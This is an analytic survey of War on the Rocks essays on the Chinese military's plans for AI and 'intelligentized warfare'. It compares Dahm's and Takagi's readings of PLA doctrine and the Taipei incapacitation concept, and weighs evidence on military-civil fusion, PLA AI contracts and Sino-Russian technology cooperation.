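# War on the Rocks on Chinese military AI and "intelligentized" warfare

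## What is War on the Rocks, and what does "intelligentized warfare" mean?

War on the Rocks is an American website that publishes essays and podcasts on strategy, defence and foreign affairs. Since at least 2020, its contributors have written about how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), intend to use artificial intelligence. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. PLA theorists expect a new form of war centred on AI and autonomous machines, which they call "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争). The website's contributors disagree about what the PLA means by the term and how much of this kind of warfare exists outside the PLA's own journals.

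### The site and its contributors

Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks in 2013. He had worked at think tanks in Washington and London and, according to the site's *Ryan Evans* page, as a civilian with the US Army in Afghanistan. He described the site's origins to the historian Philip Zelikow in *Ryan Evans on 10 Years of War on the Rocks* (Zelikow and Evans, 2023). On the site's *About* page, the editors write that experience is the one principle their contributors share, and that contributors include former diplomats, officers, intelligence professionals and scholars of war. They also write that they impose no conclusions on authors. Several essays on China end with a note that the views are the author's own and not those of an employer or, in one case, the US Navy.

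Some of what the site offers is only for paying members. Evans has described membership as the way the business earns money without compromising its mission. According to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of American advocacy and media organizations, the site has a members-only discussion forum called War Hall and had roughly 900 paying members in 2017.

Writers on Chinese military AI use quite different evidence and address different questions. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) draws on articles in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, and other official media. It concludes that AI serves an older Chinese plan to paralyse an enemy's information networks. *New Tech, New Concepts* (Takagi, 2022) treats human cognition as central, and *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare* (Takagi, 2022) asks whether the war in Ukraine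 will change Chinese thinking about cognitive warfare. *How AI Would — and Wouldn't — Factor Into a U.S.-Chinese War* (Stephenson and Fedasiuk, 2022) examines the PLA's investments and expects the earliest effects to come from smart munitions, maintenance and logistics. *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024) covers military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between its civilian economy and its military. The most recent article, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), relies on keyword counts from eight and a half years of the PLA Daily.

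| Date | Author | Background at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2020 | Dahm | Researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory; retired US Navy intelligence officer | The PLA's internal debate on AI |
| 12 August 2020 | Bendett and Kania | Analysts attached to the Center for a New American Security | Chinese–Russian technology cooperation |
| 13 April 2022 | Takagi | Colonel, Japan Ground Self-Defense Force | AI and cognitive warfare |
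| 3 May 2022 | Stephenson and Fedasiuk | Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Stephenson is a former US Navy officer | AI in a war between the United States and China |
| 22 July 2022 | Takagi | As above | Lessons from Ukraine for cognitive warfare |
| 13 August 2024 | Tobin and colleagues | Tobin is a former China director on the US National Security Council staff | Military-civil fusion and systems rivalry |
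| 20 August 2026 | Lim | Professor of international relations, Aoyama Gakuin University, Tokyo | AI and the purge of senior commanders |

The site has also run essays on the PLA that deal less directly with AI, including three by Joel Wuthnow, Rob Pierce and Christopher Nye on how Xi's purges are affecting the officer corps. Lim responds to all three. The intended reader is often an American defence planner. Dahm ends with advice to the Pentagon, and Stephenson and Fedasiuk want it to spend more on ways to defeat Chinese AI systems, but Lim makes no recommendations.

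### What Elsa Kania published there

Elsa Kania is a prominent writer on the PLA and AI, but she published little of her work in War on the Rocks. Andrew Erickson's *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021) lists more than a hundred of her publications, and only one appeared on the site: "The Resilience of Sino-Russian High-Tech Cooperation", written with Samuel Bendett in August 2020. Both are listed as adjunct experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Erickson calls his list selective, and it ends in June 2021, so she may have written others for the site. The closest other item on the list is her contribution to a May 2018 round table on whether the United States and China had entered a new Cold War. It appeared in the *Texas National Security Review*, a journal that War on the Rocks helps to publish with the University of Texas.

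Her best-known work on the PLA and AI came out elsewhere. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) surveyed Chinese thinking on AI in war for CNAS. She published a Brookings Institution paper on "AI weapons" in April 2020 and an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in May 2021. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) studied the PLA's command systems for a Dutch think tank.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

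PLA theorists divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives a force engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化, which some translate as "informationization") connects these with sensors and networks, and the side that controls information has the advantage. Intelligentization (智能化) would give machines part of the work of sensing, sorting and deciding. The Chinese suffix 化 works like the English "-ization", so each term refers to a process, and an army can be partway through two at once.

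The PLA has been in that position for years. Kania traces its first efforts at "command automation", roughly what Western forces call command, control and communications systems, to a pilot project that Premier Zhou Enlai approved in 1973. The government said in its 2002 defence white paper that war was moving towards informatization. Dahm recounts that military writers then argued for years over what that meant and arrived at a doctrine that put control of information at the centre of operations. Yet in the summer of 2017, when the PLA turned ninety, Xi declared only that it had "basically completed mechanization" and was moving quickly towards strong informatized forces, so informatization was still unfinished when intelligentization began.

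PLA authors want to start a third stage early because they believe their forces trail the American military. They think a change in the form of war gives a latecomer a chance to overtake the leader, whose investments in the old form lose some of their value. Dahm found them using a racing phrase for this, "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车). *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reports the same hope under the name "leapfrog development", and mentions one writer who expected *Star Wars* to become real.

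It is less clear whether the third stage amounts to a new kind of war. Several writers Dahm read describe intelligentized warfare as a highly evolved form of informatized warfare, a contest between networked forces that still depends on information moving through digital systems. Some had begun to treat intelligentization as a separate stage, though. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports a more conditional view, that the change could prove revolutionary depending on how far AI develops. In the version Iida describes, officers and AI would routinely share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Bassler and Noon wrote in September 2021 that the PLA had not fixed a definition, which leaves room for all of these views.

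### The 2019 white paper in two languages

A good deal of this argument rests on one sentence in the defence white paper that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2019, its first in four years. In the English version, war is evolving towards the "informationized" kind, and "intelligent warfare" is "on the horizon". Dahm translated the Chinese (战争形态加速向信息化战争演变，智能化战争初现端倪) differently. In his version, the form of war is "accelerating toward an informationized warfare evolution", and there are indications that intelligentized warfare "is emerging". The English suggests an army still on its way to the second stage, but Dahm takes the Chinese to mean that informationized war is already here and is turning into something else.

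He is right that the English loses some of the meaning. The official translators dropped the word for "accelerating" (加速). They also translated the technical term 智能化 as the everyday adjective "intelligent", so a reader without Chinese could easily miss that the government was naming the next stage in the PLA's own sequence. And 初现端倪 means that the first signs have already appeared, while "on the horizon" makes this kind of warfare sound further off.

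The sentence gives less support to Dahm's larger claim of continuity. Word for word, its first clause reads "form of war, accelerating, towards informatized war, evolves". This would ordinarily mean that war is evolving towards informatized war at a growing pace, so the official English is right on that point. That reading also matches what Xi had said about the PLA two years before. The newspaper articles are better evidence for continuity because they make the point outright.

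A "form of war" (战争形态) is an official judgement about the conditions that will drive how wars are fought. After the 2002 white paper, a judgement of this kind set off the debate that produced a doctrine, and Dahm expected the 2019 sentence to do the same. He also warned outsiders not to treat articles in the PLA Daily as orders, because they are contributions to a debate, even though they have the military establishment's tacit approval.

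Which account is right matters a good deal for forecasting Chinese behaviour. If intelligentized war is informatized war carried further, existing PLA doctrine is a fair guide to what the PLA will want from AI, starting with tools to find and break the links between an enemy's forces. If it is a real departure, that doctrine is a less useful guide. Takagi leans towards the second view. He compares American weapons of the information age to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German armour bypassed in 1940.

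### When the term became official

In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi dates the Chinese government's first mention of intelligentized warfare to 2019, the year of the white paper. He later notes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that intelligentization was mentioned three times at the 2022 party congress but not at all in 2017.

The 2017 speech contradicts him, because in that October report to the congress Xi told the PLA to "Accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (军事智能化). Kania quoted the line from Xinhua, the state news agency, in an April 2019 article for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, and Andrew Erickson excerpts the article. She read the line as raising intelligentization to a guiding concept for modernizing the armed forces.

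The date Takagi gives is defensible in a narrow sense. In 2017 Xi was speaking as party leader about a programme for building up the PLA, while in 2019 the State Council, a government body, was describing a form of war. But the party commands the PLA, so October 2017 is the better date for official adoption.

Military theorists were already discussing the idea before Xi's sentence in October 2017 gave it the party's approval. Kania used "intelligentized" warfare in the title of her testimony to a US congressional commission that February, and in June she wrote about the PLA's interest in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten champions at the board game Go. In July the State Council issued a national AI plan that called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

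Intelligentized warfare did not become settled doctrine when it was adopted as a goal. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, dates the decisive turn to the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University that treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. But a year after that edition, Bassler and Noon found neither an agreed definition nor a formal plan. The most likely explanation is that the university was teaching the idea before the high command had worked it out. Kania, comparing earlier editions, had suggested that the university's textbook might carry less authority than its counterpart from the Academy of Military Science, which is more directly involved in making strategy.

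At the 2022 congress Xi called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned combat forces". The navy's newspaper later ran a series explaining intelligent warfare to its own personnel, and Andrew Erickson (2024) circulated English translations of two of the articles. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By March 2026 they were describing intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities. In July 2026 Xi called for more unmanned and AI technology.

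## What do the essays say the PLA wants AI for?

Xi's calls for more AI don't specify what the PLA would do with it. Dahm's June 2020 essay and Takagi's April 2022 essay give the fullest answers on War on the Rocks. Dahm thinks the PLA wants AI mainly to break the networks that connect an enemy's forces. Takagi thought the PLA wanted it to control the enemy's will, beginning with presidents and commanders. He has since moved considerably away from that position, but a July 2026 essay on a Chinese concept for subduing Taipei revives part of it.

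### Dahm: break the network first

Dahm starts from what he calls the PLA's overarching strategy, system-of-systems confrontation. A modern force is a set of connected systems in which sensors find targets, data links carry the reports, headquarters decide, and ships, aircraft and missile units act. PLA theorists believe that information binds these parts together, so an attacker can cut the flow of information instead of destroying the parts one by one.

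Dahm describes a two-step method. The PLA first tries to crash the enemy's information networks with explosives and means such as jamming and cyberattack. Once the enemy's units can no longer work as one force, the PLA destroys them separately with long-range precision weapons. If the first step succeeds, much of the second may be unnecessary.

AI serves mainly the first step. Military networks are vast, and Dahm expects AI to manage them in future, so he concludes that only AI could analyse and attack them in real time. He presents this as following from PLA doctrine but does not quote a PLA author saying it. He thinks American assessments dwell on the second step, in which drones and other autonomous weapons make coordinated lethal attacks. The PLA was developing such weapons too, but he judged that in 2020 it was focused on finding the key elements whose loss would paralyse the rest.

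He draws six principles from the debate in Chinese official media:

1. Intelligentized warfare is an evolution of informatized warfare.
2. "Ubiquitous networks" (泛在网络) will shorten the distance between perceiving, judging, deciding and acting. Dahm likens them to Mosaic Warfare, an American research agency's idea of networks that commanders can quickly reconfigure.
3. AI will help with command, and above all with designing operations in advance. Outsiders often assume that PLA units would be helpless if cut off from headquarters. Dahm replies that the PLA believes it can build control into its plans and equipment beforehand. Its theorists treat war as a scientific process with calculable outcomes, and machine learning might do the calculating.
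4. AI will make new kinds of operation possible.
5. AI will let the PLA release force precisely, across a whole enemy system or on one critical node, and so impose "highly persistent paralysis".
6. The PLA must hurry, because it trails the United States.

A January 2020 article names four new operations. One is swarm attrition warfare (自主集群消耗战), in which large numbers of unmanned craft coordinate among themselves and overwhelm a defence. Another, dormant assault warfare (自主潜伏突袭战), uses autonomous weapons that lie in wait near a key target until activated. A third, cross-domain mobile warfare (自主跨域机动战), needs a highly mobile autonomous force that can strike on a large scale and at long range. Dahm presumes the PLA borrowed this idea from the US Army.

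The article names cognitive control warfare (自主认知控制战) without describing it, so Dahm turns to other articles, including one from March 2020. PLA authors like to use an American model of combat, the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They see decision-making as its bottleneck and expect autonomous systems to help one side complete the loop faster than the other. Dahm calls the PLA's ultimate goal "cognitive advantage", by which he means adapting one's own system faster than the enemy does. The term covers speed of understanding and decision and does not require controlling anyone's mind.

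Dahm names nine Chinese articles but doesn't say how he chose them. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) provide a useful check in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, because they searched by keyword and coded 52 articles from October 2017 to December 2020, most of them from the PLA Daily. The Chinese writers discussed swarms more than any other unmanned operation, and what some called "Trojan horse operations" closely resembles dormant assault. But they disagreed more than Dahm's six principles suggest. Some expected AI to make small units so effective that the PLA would need fewer of them, which is hard to reconcile with swarms of thousands. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later paper by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), supports Dahm's central point. It describes a core PLA concept of using AI to find and strike weak points in an enemy's operational system.

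### Takagi: control the enemy's will

In April 2022 Takagi argued that readings of this kind missed what was new. Chinese thinkers, Takagi wrote, had "clearly stated" that the core of intelligentized warfare was direct control of the enemy's will, with the highest decision-makers and ordinary citizens as the targets. American writers discussed AI as an aid to conventional war, and the Pentagon's 2021 report on Chinese military power defined intelligentized warfare without mentioning the cognitive domain.

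Part of his case is that a way of winning without conventional weapons would appeal to Beijing because Taiwan is hard to invade. Currents and a shallow seabed hamper submarines in the strait, anti-ship missiles threaten landing craft, and China has limited landing forces and no experience of modern war. Chinese planners could try to keep the United States out by striking its bases and satellites at the start, but that might enrage the American public and bring on the long war they hoped to avoid. China's leaders might want such a weapon because of these difficulties, but they could equally respond by building more landing ships.

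Takagi drew on Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who proposed the idea of intelligentized warfare as early as 2004, to describe what the weapon might look like. In Pang's scenario, a tiny unmanned machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, secretly enters the rooms of a president, a member of Congress or a senior commander. At a chosen moment, it threatens the target or the target's family with lethal or non-lethal means, drugs or some future form of mind control. It can convey demands by projecting text, voices and images. Citizens might be furious to learn of this, so disinformation would prepare them to accept the policies their leaders adopt under duress.

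Takagi also pointed to past thefts of personal data as existing groundwork. He attributes these thefts to China, and they include the theft of confidential records on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office. Such data would help a propagandist choose an audience, though that is much easier than putting a robot in the president's room.

### From one book to official policy

Takagi acknowledged that Pang's scenario was not an official plan and that foreigners easily mistake a Chinese officer's private book for state policy. He gave the example of *Unrestricted Warfare*, published by two air force colonels in 1999. Its English edition was subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, although China never adopted it as strategy. Takagi thought Pang's case was different because the government had taken up intelligentized warfare in 2019. He called it "remarkable" that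 Xi had officially adopted Pang's theory.

That conclusion does not follow. The 2019 white paper's sentence on intelligentized warfare does not mention controlling anyone's will, and a government can adopt a term without adopting everything its first advocate wrote about it. The definition that Takagi quotes from Chinese researchers is also evidence against the conclusion, because it lists cognition as the last of seven arenas, after land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace.

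The evidence looks even weaker in a bilingual version of the essay on the Japanese defence ministry's website, where Takagi added footnotes. He cites one page of Pang's book, in Japanese translation, for his statement about what "Chinese thinkers" regard as the core of intelligentized warfare. He does the same for his statement that China will use AI for "an entirely new purpose". His only source for the view he attributes to "many Chinese theorists" is a War on the Rocks essay by the American analyst Chris Dougherty. He cites only the white paper as evidence of official adoption.

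In his second essay, of July 2022, Takagi cited two more senior figures with views similar to Pang's. Guo Yunfei, president of a PLA university for information engineering, argued in 2020 that the cognitive domain would be the ultimate field of confrontation between major powers and that the brain could become the main battlefield. Qi Jianguo, a former deputy chief of staff, wrote that whoever controls an opponent's cognitive domain can subdue the opponent without fighting.

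Pollpeter and Kerrigan found similar ideas among their 52 articles. Two writers proposed using electrical signals to "inject" thoughts into an enemy's brain. Another, relying on unnamed media reports, wrote that American forces had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007 and that Russia had a "zombie gun". The idea of controlling minds circulates in Chinese military writing, but some of the writers who spread it accept poorly sourced claims about foreign technology.

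### Tank or bomber?

Takagi was not sure that the idea would work, and he compared AI with two earlier technologies, the tank and the bomber. In 1940 France had many tanks, often better than Germany's, but used them to support infantry. Germany built a new way of fighting around the tank and won quickly. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet had predicted that bombers would also bring quick victory, by terrifying the people of enemy capitals into forcing their governments to make peace. But no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone. Takagi wrote that the task was to find out whether AI in intelligentized warfare is more like the tank or the bomber.

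The comparison helps guard against both complacency and alarm, but it is difficult to apply in advance. Takagi noted that Germany had no tanks when it began working out its ideas, and he inferred that analysts should look for future war in military thought rather than in existing equipment. On that view, the lack of a working device like Pang's proves nothing. Analysts would need to know whether the PLA as a whole thinks as Pang does, and his book alone cannot show that.

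In April, Takagi described an option for winning without conventional weapons, but by July he expected China to keep investing in conventional forces and to use cognitive warfare alongside them. Russia had used deception cleverly when it seized Crimea in 2014, but its story of rescuing oppressed Russians won over few foreigners in 2022. Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and the United States had exposed the invasion plan in advance. Ukraine was winning foreign opinion, but troops with drones and Javelin missiles saved the capital. Takagi concluded that "cognitive warfare alone cannot win wars" and that China could not subdue Taiwan by indirect means alone.

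### Counting the PLA Daily

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in January 2025, Takagi studied a newspaper instead of a single theorist. He read every article on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all, and found that 132 referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. The most common proposed use was military decision-making, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27, operations in the cognitive domain with 14 and battlefield awareness with 10. Other articles dealt with training, logistics and weapons development.

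The articles on decision-making predict that AI will speed up commanders' decisions and forecast how battles will go. Some describe this happening in phases. Commanders would first ask a language model about similar past wars. Later, the model would draft reconnaissance and firing plans, and eventually whole operations. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat. For unmanned weapons, authors propose swarms with collective intelligence and groups of craft that attack ships from the deep sea. In logistics, AI would predict demand for supplies and plan their delivery.

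The articles on the cognitive domain are much tamer than Pang's book. They propose analysing people's data as Western companies do for advertising, then sending each group the disinformation or deepfakes most likely to influence it. Language models would help gauge public opinion and write the false stories. The articles mention brain-computer interfaces as an advanced technology of the AI age, but the methods Takagi reports are propaganda based on detailed knowledge of the audience.

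These counts are the best evidence against Takagi's original claim. If direct control of the enemy's will were the core of intelligentized warfare, one would expect more than 14 of the 132 articles to be about it. But Takagi covers only one newspaper for one year, so he cannot show a trend. He does not explain how he classified articles that proposed several uses, and the number of articles on a subject is a poor measure of the money or effort spent on it. A government would also want to keep a plan to blackmail foreign leaders out of its newspapers.

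War on the Rocks asked Takagi to revisit his 2022 essay in a March interview, *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi 2026). He says that observers often misread China's cognitive operations as an attempt at "mind control", a phrase his own essay had used to describe Pang's machine. He now judges that the intimidation of elites and the direct manipulation of senior leaders "remain largely theoretical". In his account, practical uses dominate, and PLA authors discuss cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion. As evidence that this persuasion is under way, he cites a report by Taiwan's National Security Bureau of a sharp rise in Chinese disinformation and bot activity in 2025.

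He gives the period of his PLA Daily analysis as 2023–2024, but the published study covers only 2023. Either he has extended the sample or the date is imprecise, and without newer figures the argument has to rest on the 2023 counts. He now says the central issue is whether China has built AI into its doctrine and planning so as to "compress or seize decision-making", at home and among its adversaries. This is close to what Dahm meant by cognitive advantage.

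### A concept for subduing Taipei

*Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026), published in July, returns to the subject of the enemy's will but gives AI a much smaller role. It reports on an article from the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*, a journal of military theory that circulates only in restricted military channels. In the article, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science and an instructor from a police command college propose "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" (大型城市全域失能战). They never name Taipei, but Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, both RAND analysts, identify it from references to intervention by a "strong enemy" and to China's legal claim on the city.

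The concept has three lines of effort:

- **Blockade.** The PLA cuts off supplies and information. It strikes command centres and communication hubs, and it disrupts news networks and social media with jamming, cyberattacks and AI deepfakes.
- **Precision strike.** Unmanned platforms and special forces kill commanders and operators of critical equipment, while long-range artillery hits runways, electrical substations and sewage works. The authors advise sparing power plants and reservoirs, which China would need after a landing.
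- **Cognitive attack.** Propaganda accuses Taiwan's leaders of wrongdoing and presents Beijing's cause as just. Deepfakes and algorithms that choose what each user sees would enclose soldiers and civilians in separate "information bubbles".

AI has a supporting role in this, as a tool for making and delivering propaganda. The essay does not say whether the unmanned platforms would use AI. The PLA would kill enemy commanders rather than try to control their thoughts with something like Pang's robot.

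Takagi still anticipated the purpose in an early essay. The Chinese authors call cognitive attack the "optimal means" of taking the city, and Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga explain that conventional operations would mainly serve to produce the cognitive effects. They stress that the concept is not doctrine, but they take it seriously because the Central Military Commission oversees the journal and because it fits the strategy of "national total war", under which China's civilian institutions, including its media and financial systems, would join the fighting.

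Their essay reports that Chinese analysts concluded from the war in Ukraine that the United States had made Ukraine's army far more lethal by non-military means such as sanctions, satellite communications and messaging. Some now believe that early American predictions of a quick Russian victory were a deliberate "cognitive smoke bomb" to make Moscow overconfident. Takagi had hoped the war would instead teach the PLA caution, though he warned in 2022 that Chinese theorists might not read it as Westerners did.

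### Networks, minds and firepower

Some of the disagreement between Dahm and Takagi comes from the word "cognitive", which PLA authors use very broadly. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that it covers propaganda, but also falsifying an enemy's data and tampering with the software of command systems. In Syria in 2017, Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of thirteen drones attacking their air base. One Chinese writer called this an early example of cognitive attack and a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", whereas Dahm would call it an attack on an information system.

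A third use of AI, in ordinary firepower, fits neither early essay well. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), by a RAND team led by a different Wang, found that writers in many PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025 wanted AI for "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The PLA Daily carried one or two articles a month on the subject, and Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of intelligent systems that would make "instant kills" possible. The team chose to study kill chains and logistics because others had already covered cognitive warfare, so its findings cannot show that the PLA cares less about persuasion.

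They weaken Dahm's claim that America wants AI for lethal strikes while China wants it to paralyze an enemy. A faster kill chain can hit a command post or a data link, as his first step requires, but it can hit ships and tanks just as well. The PLA evidently wants AI for both paralysis and lethal strikes, and Takagi's 27 articles on unmanned weapons suggest the same.

All these writers describe a PLA that hopes to win without wearing down an enemy's entire force, and that values AI for quickly finding what to hit or whom to persuade. They differ over what causes the enemy's defeat. In Dahm's account, an army that loses its networks is beaten whatever its soldiers feel. In the Taipei concept, losing the networks isolates people so that propaganda can work on them, and the city falls when they stop wanting to resist.

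A missile strike on a communications hub would fit either plan, so the other targets would show which one the PLA was following. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga note that systems confrontation generally avoids civilian targets, while the Taipei concept includes sewage works and civilian news networks from the start. They suggest two signs that the wider PLA has adopted the Taipei concept: traces of it in exercises aimed at Taiwan, and continued investment in the cognitive capabilities it calls for.

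## Where do the essays say China's military AI comes from?

War on the Rocks contributors have examined two possible sources of the PLA's AI, China's civilian economy and Russia. The evidence for the civilian economy is much stronger.

### Military-civil fusion according to "Beyond Fusion"

Tobin and colleagues begin with Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, who in 2007 urged China to pursue "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics". The idea was older. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, and FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the term to the late 1990s. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 he set up a commission to run it, with himself in charge. That October he told the party congress that fusion should help build an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", meaning a system that can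 mobilize the resources of the state and society together. Almost every provincial and city government formed its own fusion committee.

Officials began using the term less in 2019, after American criticism. Tobin and colleagues do not see this as a retreat, because officials largely replaced the term with the phrase about an integrated national system.

Tobin and colleagues think Washington has misread military-civil fusion in two ways. First, American officials have tried to contain it with narrow export controls, an approach known as "a small yard and high fence". Such controls work only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones, and China has deliberately blurred that line. The 2022 controls, for instance, followed the discovery of American chip technology in a supercomputer built to help develop hypersonic missiles for the PLA. Second, China specialists have been reluctant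 to say whether fusion works. Tobin and colleagues think nearly ten years is long enough to judge the policy, and they call it a success.

The essays' main examples are satellites, ships and supercomputers. BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS, has 58 operational satellites. Chinese yards built 5 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1999 and led the world in both merchant and naval hulls by 2023. The navy's newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, was assembled in the same facilities as commercial ships, some for foreign customers. The Tianhe supercomputers serve both the military and civilian companies.

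None of these examples is about AI, and in two of them the technology spread from the military to civilians. BeiDou began as a military system and later gained civilian users. A PLA university did most of the work on the Tianhe supercomputers, which companies now use too. The shipyards are a better example of civilian industry serving the armed forces, but their rise began long before 2015, so ordinary industrial policy may explain much of it. The essay is more guarded about AI. It lists America's growing lead in AI, as of mid-2024, and China's weakening economy as the two main obstacles to fusion.

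The authors want the United States to treat fusion as part of a "systems rivalry" between the party and the democracies, and to look for weak points in China's system to exploit. They suggest a White House official for economic security to coordinate export controls and sanctions and work with allies. They also want closer attention to basic research, since current rules cover the transfer of technology better than that of knowledge. Their largest request is for factories, because they see China's capacity to manufacture at scale as its main advantage. They hope that American strength in software and AI can help offset it.

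### Four myths about fusion

Kania and Lorand Laskai were much more sceptical three years earlier, in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They addressed four beliefs they thought were common in Washington: that Xi invented fusion, that it gave China a clear and perhaps decisive advantage, that Chinese law required companies to take part, and that nearly all of them already did.

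They answered that fusion was still mostly an aspiration. Large state-owned firms dominated the arms business and had little reason to let competitors in. Private companies seeking military work had to meet licensing and secrecy requirements, and could often earn more from civilian customers. They saw Xi's hard push for fusion as a sign of weakness, a response to earlier attempts that had stalled. They accepted that the party could force a company to hand over technology without needing a law, but they saw it using incentives more than coercion. They also doubted that orders from above could produce a working network of inventors and suppliers.

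Since 2015 officials had set up more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion. Kania and Laskai found signs that some funds did not spend what they raised, and that some claimed to have raised more than they had, so the money did not prove that fusion was succeeding. They also noted that Chinese experts use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system too, and think the United States has more of it than any other country.

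The two accounts disagree about American policy. In May 2020 the Trump administration restricted visas for some Chinese students and researchers, in an order that described fusion as a way "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". Kania and Laskai thought that definition had little to do with China's actual policy and feared it would cast suspicion on Chinese researchers in general. Tobin and colleagues, one of whom helped write the administration's China strategy that month, say the measure applied to a very narrow group.

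Some of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as success. Tobin and colleagues look at what the Chinese economy as a whole can make. Kania and Laskai look at whether private firms can get military work, and a shipyard's output is little evidence of that. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) still called the policy a consequential part of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States and thought it might matter especially in fields such as robotics and AI.

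### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Contract records offer a more direct test. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They then sorted the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that do not report any state ownership.

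| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts won | Total published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The number of state-owned firms and their contract total are calculated from the study's other figures.)

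Nontraditional vendors won nearly half the contracts in this group but only about a quarter of the money, while state-owned firms received more than 60 percent. The biggest winner was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state electronics conglomerate, with 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. Its contracts included a translation system and a decision aid.

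Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. Most are small and sell a narrow range of products, such as drones, simulators or software for combining data. Universities with no special defence role also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, one of them for software to generate virtual targets for drones. Just over half of the research institutions' contracts went to bodies outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA.

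These figures partly contradict the 2021 picture of a military cut off from private technology. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they are recorded as bidding for, and state firms won 63 percent. The comparison is rough, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders and omits the rest. The label "nontraditional" can also mislead. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known sales of this kind by a company outside the state sector. But its founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company.

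The data also leaves out a great deal, including classified contracts. The 2,090 notices that give a value total only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The researchers did not categorize the more than a thousand organizations that won only one contract each. McFaul and colleagues also cannot say whether fusion policy brought the private firms in or whether they came because China's technology sector had grown.

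Still, the study supports Kania and Laskai's view that the state conglomerates would be hard to dislodge, at least from the largest contracts. Tobin and colleagues have a good case that narrow controls miss many suppliers, since most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions are under no US sanctions. But only 3,789 organizations bid for this work in two years, a very small part of Chinese business, so the study doesn't support the idea that nearly every company is involved.

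### Russia as a partner

Bendett and Kania (2020), in *The Resilience of Sino-Russian High-Tech Cooperation*, asked whether China and Russia could help each other get around American sanctions and export controls. The two governments had declared 2020 and 2021 to be years of scientific and technical cooperation, with 800 events planned. At a forum in Xiamen in November 2019, companies had signed agreements for 15 projects worth nearly $1.1 billion, in fields including aviation and aerospace. Russia lacked China's money and huge market, while China lacked Russia's strong mathematicians and engineers.

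In AI, though, most of the help the essay describes went from China to Russia. China's Huawei, the most visible foreign investor in Russian AI, opened an AI laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in March 2020. A Russian business official complained that the Chinese had once come to study Russia's AI work, but that Russia now ranked between twentieth and sixtieth in the world.

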